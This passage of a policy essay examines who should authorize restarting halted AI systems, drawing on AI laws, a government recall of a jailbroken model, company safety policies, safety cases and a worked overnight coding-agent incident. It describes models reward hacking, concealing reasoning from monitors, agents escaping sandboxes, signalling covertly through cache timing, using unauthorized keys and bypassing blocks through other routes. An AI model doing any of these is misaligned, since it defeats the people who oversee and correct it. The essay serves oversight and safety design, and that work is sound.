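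| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | Providers revoke the license of a customer who disables the labeling of AI content | The customer presumably needs a new license |

Only the European law, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law target a system in operation. The others stop a service or a particular use of a system, but the system may keep running for someone else.

Seven in forty depends partly on how Perez counted. His forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and contain no stopping rule. Counting them as one law would raise the share from less than a fifth to a quarter, or seven in twenty-eight. On the other hand, he included Korea's 2026 law only because an order to correct a violation might force a company to stop providing its system.

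He also relied on unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese texts, and says his list is probably incomplete. The list leaves out laws that govern older activities in which people now use AI, such as driving. For example, it doesn't cover the power California used to suspend the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. His finding therefore applies only to rules written for AI in general. A driverless car or a medical device may have a clearer route back into service under its own industry's laws.

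California's proposed PAUSE Act, which never became law, would have set a specific restart rule for chatbots that people use for company. If a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, and a user in distress might have been left waiting for a reply.

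### A hospital under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a hospital's software starts ranking some heart patients too low.

Article 14 requires the provider to let the person overseeing the software, such as a nurse, interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which here would probably mean that staff rank the patients themselves. It also doesn't specify what must happen before somebody turns the software back on. The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter about a factory press, which must not start when somebody releases the emergency stop.

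Under Article 26, the hospital must suspend its use of the software if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The suspension covers only this hospital, so others may keep using the software until someone else acts.

The duty presumably ends when the hospital no longer has reason to consider the software risky. But a hospital usually can't inspect the model, so it would have to rely heavily on the provider's word that an update had fixed the problem. The Act does not require the regulator to agree before the hospital resumes using the software.

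Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A corrected system can apparently return to use, and the provider initially decides whether it complies.

If the software has caused a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. The provider must also investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. At Salem, lubricating the breaker parts destroyed evidence about the causes. Under Article 26, the hospital must also keep the automatic logs it controls, which could show how the software ranked each patient.

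Regulators have several further powers:

- Under Article 79, the national authority can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the operator fails to act, the authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself.
- Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must require measures to ensure that it "no longer presents that risk".
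- Article 83 lets the authority restrict or remove a system over missing paperwork or markings.
- Article 93 lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies many different products. A company that refuses risks a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 82 comes closest to a test for restarting because it describes the condition the system must reach. A regulator applying it to the hospital's software could ask for evidence that the new version ranks heart patients correctly, but the article does not specify how much evidence is enough or who must certify it. None of these powers lets an authority use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

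The duties can also fall on a company that is poorly equipped to fix the fault. If another firm substantially modifies the software or sells it under its own name, that firm becomes the provider. The original developer must help the new provider comply with the Act, but Perez notes that this duty is aimed at assessing the system before it goes on the market. The Act has no specific provision on helping with a stop or a restart.

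### Reports in California and a bill in Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The law does not let the office halt a model, so the office has no role in approving a restart.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor, would go further. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and it was still a proposal when Perez completed his survey in early October. Its sponsors cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed on July 21. However, the sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, so Lieu was already working on it before the disclosure.

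The bill covers companies above set levels of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. After a defined incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use these controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the secretary would consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The response could start with slowing the model down and escalate in steps to a full shutdown. The Office of Rep. Lieu lists penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

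A company under an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry. The weights are the numbers set during training that largely determine how the model behaves, and telemetry is the record of what it did. With both, investigators could run the same version again on the same inputs and test whether a proposed fix prevents the failure. The laboratory that examined the Saudi plant's controller had no such record. Perez found no other proposal with such a rule for weights and telemetry.

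The bill is less clear about how an order ends. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, the secretary would have to decide within five days, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. If the company and the secretary each took the full time allowed, the model could be off for a week before the secretary decided.

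These appeals let a company argue that the order was wrong. A company that accepts the order and repairs its model needs to know what it must show to have the order lifted. Perez notes that the bill sets neither a time limit nor conditions for resuming. The secretary would presumably decide, but could ask each company for different evidence.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable had additional classifiers, programs that recognized requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

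Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

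The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It described the method as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

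Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company thought no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would have to stop.

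The last argument applies to restarts too, because a model could never return if its developer first had to prove that no jailbreak was possible. The comparison with other models also suggests that this demonstration gave attackers little they did not already have. But finding easy flaws in one program does not show what the same request would find in a harder one, and Fable was built on a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. So the government had some reason to stop the model briefly while it checked, though that reason would weaken as days passed without a public explanation.

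Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and Perez writes that the government validated the fix. Access then returned in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The government issued the directive and Anthropic withdrew both models |
| June 26 | The New York Times reported that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos |
| June 30 | The government lifted its export controls on both models |
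| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the last two dates. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce". Fable was in fact unavailable for 19 days.

The Commerce Department had the authority to decide whether Anthropic could restart its models. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had received notice that the department had lifted the controls and would begin restoring access the next day. Like resetting a machine after an automatic shutdown, lifting the controls allowed Anthropic to restart the models but did not turn them on.

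The government required Anthropic to fix the weakness before Fable could return, but did not specify how officials would test the fix or how often it would be allowed to fail. Existing AI policy did not specify this either. Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week before the directive, set up a voluntary program for testing models before release and, by its own terms, did not authorize mandatory licensing.

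The missing number matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that officials had tested 300 variations of the jailbreak and the new classifier had blocked them all. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Salem's breakers, up to 1 percent of such attempts might still succeed. If each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, P is about 63 percent. A useful standard would therefore specify how many attempts the classifier must withstand, or how quickly the company must catch someone who keeps trying. Anthropic already relied partly on the second approach, since it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks.

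Perez considers the staged return a good example of what AI laws lack, because it depended on evidence that the company had fixed the problem. But unlike the 737 MAX's regulator, the government published no standard for the fix, so Anthropic's users had to trust that its private test was good.

He proposes that an emergency order should give its reasons, state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. It should also expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. An expiry date would protect a company from officials who fail to lift an order, but it could also let a dangerous model return because officials missed the deadline to renew the order. Some researchers have proposed the opposite default, in which processors stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization, so a late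 decision would keep a safe model off.

### What the companies' own policies say

The three largest American developers of frontier models have each published a policy on severe risks. Perez examined the versions below and found that none provides for halting a model already in use. They are somewhat more specific about when development or a release may go ahead:

| Company and policy | What it may hold back | Condition for going ahead |
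|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Further development of a model at the Critical level | The company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Release outside the company | The remaining risk is acceptable after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and release, depending on what competitors are doing | The policy promises delay "as needed" |

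OpenAI's policy has the most definite condition for ending a halt, but read literally, it would let the company resume development once it had written down what the safeguards should be, before showing that they worked. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused only the internal work that lacked stronger security controls and continued development.

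Google DeepMind's test assesses the danger that remains with safeguards in place, including the chance that somebody, or the model itself, will get around them. This is closer to what people need to know before a restart. The company applies the test before releasing a model. It could reasonably apply it again before returning a withdrawn model to service, but its policy contains no procedure for this.

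Anthropic's wording allows a delay to last as long as the danger does, but readers cannot tell from it when the delay should end. The policy commits the company to delay in two of three scenarios about its competitors. A delay could therefore end because the competition had changed, even if the model was no safer.

The company has also ended delays that it had not yet disclosed, so outsiders could not ask what justified resuming. On August 31, 2026, it disclosed that in February it had rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after finding that the model was "reward hacking", or scoring well on tasks without doing what their designers intended. In April it had frozen the environments it used for reinforcement learning.

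Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they do not find its most serious risks acceptable. Unlike the three company policies, this commitment covers models already in use. The signatory judges the risks itself, so it presumably also decides when the model can return.

According to Anthropic's policy, another difficulty with letting the developer judge is that AI systems that can automate research may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be able to hide evidence. The policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such analyses. Perez calls this a poor safeguard against a system that can tamper with the evidence. A developer deciding whether to restart such a model would need records that the model could not change. Perez separately proposes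 keeping essential records where an AI agent cannot access them.

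## How should restart authority work for an AI system that has halted itself?

The person who set the task can reasonably restart an AI agent that has stopped to ask for permission. If the agent halted after trying to get around a control, somebody who doesn't need the task finished should decide. If the fault seems to lie in the model, the developer should decide, and an outside body should be able to object, because the decision affects every copy of the model. None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume, so the support for this division of authority comes from argument and from experience in other industries.

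### Who could hold the authority

Users answer quickly and know what they wanted. When an agent stops because it can't tell whether it may delete an old folder, perhaps only the user can say. But users rarely see what an agent has done to other people's systems, and a user who tires of confirming actions can often change a setting and give up the power to refuse them. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes a coding agent might produce, such as reading a file of passwords, and worked out who had to take part in each. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask for approval, it could produce 597 of them, but needed the user's participation for 279. In Full Access mode, it could produce all 599 alone. Google's Gemini CLI needed the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes in its default mode, but for only seven in a mode named Yolo.

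The operator is the organization that runs the agent on its systems, often the user's employer. It controls the accounts and the network logs, so it can find out whether the agent changed anything it should not have. It also has a reason to be careful that an individual user may lack, because it suffers if the agent damages those systems. But it loses money while the work is stopped, and it usually can't examine the model.

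A safety team at the developer can examine the model and compare halts across many customers. It can also respond quickly. When an OpenAI model reached the internet during training in September 2026, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

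The difficulty is that the team works for the company that wants the restart. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Giving the head of safety a veto may help less than it seems to, because executives fill the post and might choose someone more accommodating if it carries a veto than if it is only advisory.

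An outside evaluator has no product to release. Dario Amodei's plan would give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could read the same records as the safety team. But their role in the plan is to monitor safety practices, and monitoring doesn't include the power to keep a system stopped. A law could give a regulator that power, but no regulator could review thousands of halted sessions a day, so it would have to concentrate on cases where the whole model was in doubt.

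Some halts come from temporary failures, such as a timed-out connection or a busy server, and the same request works a minute later. Automatic retry suits these cases, and nobody needs to review them. It is a poor response to a blocked action, because the agent may reach the same result by another route. Chen and colleagues found that the Plan mode of OpenCode, another coding agent, stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor but lets it change the same files through typed commands. A retry that finishes the task may therefore have bypassed the block, and a log that recorded only the outcome would show it as a success. It seems safer to limit automatic retries to repeating the identical request two or three times after a failure such as a timeout.

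### Where the industrial comparison fails

Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so if one copy halts because of a tendency in the model, all the others have the same tendency, although their instructions and tools may never bring it out. A worn breaker at Salem was more limited evidence about breakers elsewhere, because those had different histories of use and maintenance. If investigators rerun a halted session 100 times and the agent attempts the forbidden action twice, a developer with 5,000 similar sessions running should expect about 100 of them to attempt it too. Deciding what to do about those other sessions then matters much more than deciding whether to restart the one that halted.

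Copies can also influence one another. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an expert who worries that a copy that had turned against people might give all the other copies the argument that persuaded it. The expert proposes using a variety of models that are unlikely to share the same faults.

This matters when one model approves another's work. Codex has a mode in which an AI reviewer replaces the user, and Chen and colleagues count the two as separate participants. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 requests and an independent reviewer misses 1 in 20 of those actions. Then 1 request in 20,000 would lead to harm. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent's model with the same blind spot, it might miss nearly all of them, and the rate would stay close to 1 in 1,000.

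Restarting a single agent costs almost nothing. No xenon builds up and no brake wears, so careless restarts have no natural limit. If a restarted agent had a 2 percent chance of getting past a block each time, 20 restarts would give it a 33 percent chance of doing so at least once. (A large training run is different, because a delay can cost the developer a great deal.)

Because an AI system is easy to restart, investigators can rerun a session in a sealed environment as often as they like. They can also test new safeguards on records of past sessions. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today. But a recording can't show how the agents would have responded to the new controls.

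Stopping a power press also stops its work, but an AI agent that halts may already have started other agents, scheduled a job for 3 a.m. or handed a task to another company's service. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In Codex, according to Chen and colleagues, a child agent has the same authority as the agent that created it, so halting the parent does not reduce what the child can do. Perez also analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, using two language models to classify them. Where somebody could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority. A review after an agent's shutdown therefore has to find everything the agent started, because a restart could otherwise leave two agents doing the same job.

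The halted system may also produce much of the evidence about itself. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. That claim is hard to check, but a written record can be incomplete even when it is honest. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in OpenAI's security tests found they could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A reviewer who read only the agents' messages might miss this communication.

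Salem's breakers could not affect the printout that showed they had failed. The Saudi plant is a closer comparison to a halted AI system, because the Triton malware had got into the plant's safety equipment. In both cases, investigators need records from outside the system they are investigating.

### Continuing, going back or retraining

Restarting an AI system can mean any of three operations, which preserve different things:

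| Type of restart | What it keeps | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the session | The model, the conversation, the plan and the changed files | The plan that led to the halt may still guide the agent |
| Returning to a saved state | The model and everything recorded before the save | The cause may be older than the save |
| Retraining | Usually the base model and much of the training data | The model may have learned to pass the test without losing the tendency |

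Continuing the session saves the most work. It suits an agent that stopped to ask a question, since the answer may be all it needs. It is riskier after a series of blocked actions, because everything that led the agent to try them is still in the conversation. A user who types "go ahead" may mean to approve only the next step, but the agent may take it as approval of the whole plan. The user should state what the approval covers and when it ends, as with permission for a train to pass a red signal.

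Returning an agent to a saved state removes the later conversation and file changes, but it doesn't recall an email or cancel a job running on another computer. If the agent was following a malicious instruction hidden in a document, and the document was already in the workspace when the software saved the workspace, the restarted agent may read the instruction again. Going back can also erase the record of what happened, so investigators should copy the halted state first. A developer can also return a training run to an earlier version of the model, but that version may have already learned the unwanted behavior without yet showing it.

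Retraining changes the weights, often starting from a model the developer already has. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hoped to apply more reinforcement learning to the same base model (the model before this training). This is reasonable if the problem arose during reinforcement learning, but if it came from the base model, the new version might inherit it.

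In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argues more generally that a developer who keeps repairing each failure and carrying on is "sitting on a time bomb". Each repair removes a failure that somebody noticed, so the remaining failures may be the ones that tests don't detect. Retraining also makes earlier test results less useful, because they describe a model with different weights.

A misaligned model can also affect systems that nobody has halted, because developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models' answers. OpenAI wants its training process to identify every such use of a misaligned model so that staff can remove the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Otherwise a developer could withdraw a model but keep training its successor on data the withdrawn model had produced.

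### Safety cases for continuing a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. Ideally, the documentation that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 as a condition for continuing frontier training would amount to one.

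In a simplified case for restarting a run, the main claim might be that the run's agents will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on three others: that the agents cannot easily escape the sandbox, that monitoring will detect an escape in time, and that staff can stop the run. Evidence for these could come from simulated attacks, replays of old incidents and drills with the stop control. If the control fails in a drill, everyone can see that the third claim no longer holds.

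A safety case written before a halt can guide the restart. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media. The team could go back to the safety case written when the system was released to the public and judge whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient.

The training team would not be the only judge of its own argument. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the review OpenAI proposed:

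1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
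4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI wants staff to begin a plan for pausing every affected run at once. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to look for the root cause, such as removing part of the training to see whether the behavior still appears. The company would publish its findings after the investigation.

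The dissenting report is probably the most useful part of this arrangement. At Salem, nobody had the job of arguing that the explanation for the February 22 shutdown was incomplete. The vetoes are weaker protection, because all three holders are company executives, and two of them have research to deliver. In 卜's account, the committee and the auditors can examine the case but have no veto. Thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't depend on a single level of management.

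OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. Thezvi doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries that a list of risks leaves out those nobody has thought of.

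OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but a restart rule would be stronger if it specified when the group must do so.

### What restarts could teach an agent

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong explained in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) how interruptions can distort what an agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in.

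Suppose, using invented figures, that sorting earns 6 points a day and carrying earns 10, but half of carrying days end in a shutdown and earn nothing. Carrying then averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable the off switch. A robot could also learn to seek interruptions if, for example, the person who carried it in always gave it easy, well-rewarded work afterward.

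Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices, and uses learning methods in which overrides don't distort the long-run results. Q-learning, a common method, already has this property under certain conditions because it values an action by the best choices that could follow it, even if a person forces a different one. Sarsa, another method, needs a modification because it learns from the choices the agent actually makes. Developers often train language-model agents by scoring whole attempts, so the proof does not automatically apply to them. Perez concludes that research on systems that resist interruption has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

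The same reasoning can be extended to restarts. An agent does not usually change its weights during a session, so a restart teaches the model something only if the developer trains on such sessions or imitates them in training. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point. The agent meets a block, and a trick for getting around it works 60 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing:

| What the agent does | Average score if 1 in 10 halted tasks restarts | Average score if 9 in 10 restart |
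|---|---|---|
| Uses the trick | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stops and asks, then finishes if allowed | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If restarts are rare, training rewards an agent for using a trick instead of halting to ask. Easy restarts make asking more rewarding, but they may also teach the agent to ask when it doesn't need to. An agent with an 80 percent chance of finishing a permitted task alone would score better by halting first if the reviewer who restarted it also helped with the task. The agent might also learn which explanations persuade reviewers, whether or not they are true.

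Scoring the decision to stop separately from the decision to restart would work better. If every stop earned 0.7 points whatever the reviewer later decided, stopping would score higher than the trick but lower than an honest attempt at a permitted task. The agent would gain nothing by persuading the reviewer, and reviewers could be as strict as the danger required without teaching agents to avoid halting.

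Punishing the trick is less reliable. The developer can punish only the attempts it detects, so training may favor better-hidden ones. Training on a model's step-by-step reasoning could likewise teach the model to evade the people and programs that monitor it, so OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see that reasoning.

### A coding agent halts overnight

Suppose a travel company's programmer asks a coding agent to update the payment software on its booking site overnight. The agent tries to download a package, but the company's network filter blocks it. It tries two other download sites, and the filter blocks those too. It then finds a key in a configuration file and tries to use it to log in to the server that releases software to customers, but the server rejects the login. A control system then halts the agent because it has reached the limit of four blocked actions in ten minutes.

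The control system also halts any agents that this one started, suspends its keys and leaves it in lockout. The booking site keeps running on the old software, so the halted state is safe. The company then preserves:

- the agent's instructions, its conversation, and every command with its result
- the version of the model, its settings and its permissions
- the files as they were at the halt, and the last saved state from before the first block
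- network and server logs that the agent could not change
- a list of the agents, scheduled jobs and keys it created

The records go into write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends for agent transcripts, according to The Indian Express. The company's on-call security engineer leads the diagnosis. The programmer explains the task, and the manager of the release server confirms that nobody had authorized the login. The engineer can use another developer's model to search the logs but has to check the important entries personally.

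The programmer is right that the filter was at fault. The package had moved to a new address, and nobody had updated the filter. But that doesn't explain why the agent used a key nobody had given it. If the programmer had been able to restart the agent on their own, the filter would have seemed a sufficient explanation.

The engineer therefore reruns the task in a sealed environment. With the filter still wrong, the agent uses the key in 6 of 40 runs, or 15 percent. With the filter corrected, it doesn't use the key in any of 40 runs, but by the rule of thumb used for Salem's breakers, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent. The faulty filter triggered the behavior, but the tendency to use the key comes from the model.

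The company could decide in advance which findings allow which restart:

| Finding | Restart allowed | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter made a mistake and the agent only repeated its request | Continue the session once the filter works | The programmer |
| The task needs access that nobody granted | Continue with that access, or change the task | The manager of the system concerned |
| A document gave the agent malicious instructions | Return to a state from before the document arrived, with new keys | The security engineer |
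| The agent tried to get around a control | Start again from a saved state with less access | The head of security, who also informs the developer |
| The agent hid its actions or harmed someone outside the company | None until the developer has investigated the model | The developer's safety team, after an outside review |

The attempt to use the key puts this case in the fourth row. The server refused the login, but thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. That seems right here, because the attempt shows what the model was prepared to do.

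The company removes the key from the file and restarts the agent in stages. A new session begins from the saved state and works on a test copy of the site, with no route to the release server. If the tests succeed, a person releases the update. The agent gets its usual access back only after it has done further work without making a similar attempt.

Staff should check that any restricted mode limits what the agent can do. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini CLI could achieve 76 of the 599 outcomes in Plan mode and 552 in its default mode. OpenCode could achieve the same number in Plan mode as in its ordinary Build mode.

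Meanwhile, the developer learns that 3,000 of its customers' sessions hit a similar block each day. If 15 percent of them respond the same way, the agent tries 450 times a day to use keys that nobody gave it. The travel company can't see these attempts, and its decision to restart doesn't settle whether the other sessions should continue. The developer might restrict how the model handles keys for all customers while it prepares a fix.

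Some discoveries should move the restart decision to a higher authority, even if the case first seemed to belong in an easier row of the table. These include a blocked action that succeeded by another route, altered records, a child agent still running after the halt, and an action nobody can explain. A failed monitor or stop control should also move the decision higher, because the restart would depend on it. The person who reports any of these should not need the programmer's agreement.

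### Busy reviewers and services that cannot wait

An operator with many agents could overwhelm its reviewers. If 2,000 sessions halt in a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 333 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 42 people. Tired reviewers would start approving restarts without reading the records.

If halts are sorted so that software retries the timeouts and users answer the simple questions, perhaps one in ten needs a trained reviewer, and five people can do that work. The operator should also remove the causes of needless halts, for example by updating the network filter. Raising the limit from four blocked actions to ten would only hide the problem.

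An operator could test whether approval has become routine by adding prepared cases to the reviewers' queue, such as a long session log with an unauthorized login in the middle. If reviewers approve five out of 20 of these, they are probably missing about a quarter of similar real cases, and the operator has a reason to reduce their workload or change the kind of evidence they see. Reviewers should know that they are being tested this way, and managers should not punish them for a single miss, because reviewers who fear punishment may start refusing restarts to protect themselves.

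Refusing a restart also does harm when people depend on the system. Suppose an AI system that assigns ambulances halts during a busy evening. People could die if the restart waits until morning for a full diagnosis. The ambulance service needs a fallback it has already practiced, such as human dispatchers with a map and a telephone. Perez's proposed reforms include fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

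If the fallback can't handle all the calls, a limited restart may be safer than none. The system could suggest which ambulance to send while a dispatcher makes each decision. A senior manager could approve this for four hours, stating the reason and the unresolved risk, and would have to renew the approval if the investigation took longer. Canada's Parliament did something similar at Chalk River, but here the people responsible would have set the conditions before the emergency.

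### Rivals that keep training

Competition matters much more when a developer pauses the training of its next model than when one coding agent stays halted until morning. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

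Suppose that two more weeks of checking would save a company an average of $100 million in harm to itself. Waiting costs it $200 million in lost business if its rival keeps training, but only $50 million if the rival waits too. If p is the chance that the rival waits, the average cost is:

Cost of waiting = $200 million − p × $150 million

The company gains by waiting only if p is more than two-thirds. But an accident might also do an average of $200 million of harm to other people. Waiting would then be right whatever the rival did, because it would prevent $300 million of harm in total and cost at most $200 million. A company that considered only its own losses might still restart.

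OpenAI proposes shared standards under which each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. Companies would then not fall behind for taking more precautions, which is a strong argument for common rules. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

The proposed measurement is also difficult to verify. OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

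Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could help if it required members to tell one another when they paused and restarted, and let an outsider check. But the companies may write rules they can easily meet, and a developer that doesn't join could keep training. The Los Angeles Times lists competition with China, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

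If a competitor carries on, a company has reason to finish its safety check quickly, and perhaps to accept a little more uncertainty, but the competition doesn't make a faulty model safer. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, a company can often take the extra weeks without losing much advantage, even when its rival doesn't wait.

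A formal agreement to hold back might raise problems under competition law, but companies can also restrain themselves without one. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model available, should hold back its next large model until OpenAI or others caught up. Each company would need to know promptly when the other had resumed, and OpenAI disclosed its October restart too late for that.
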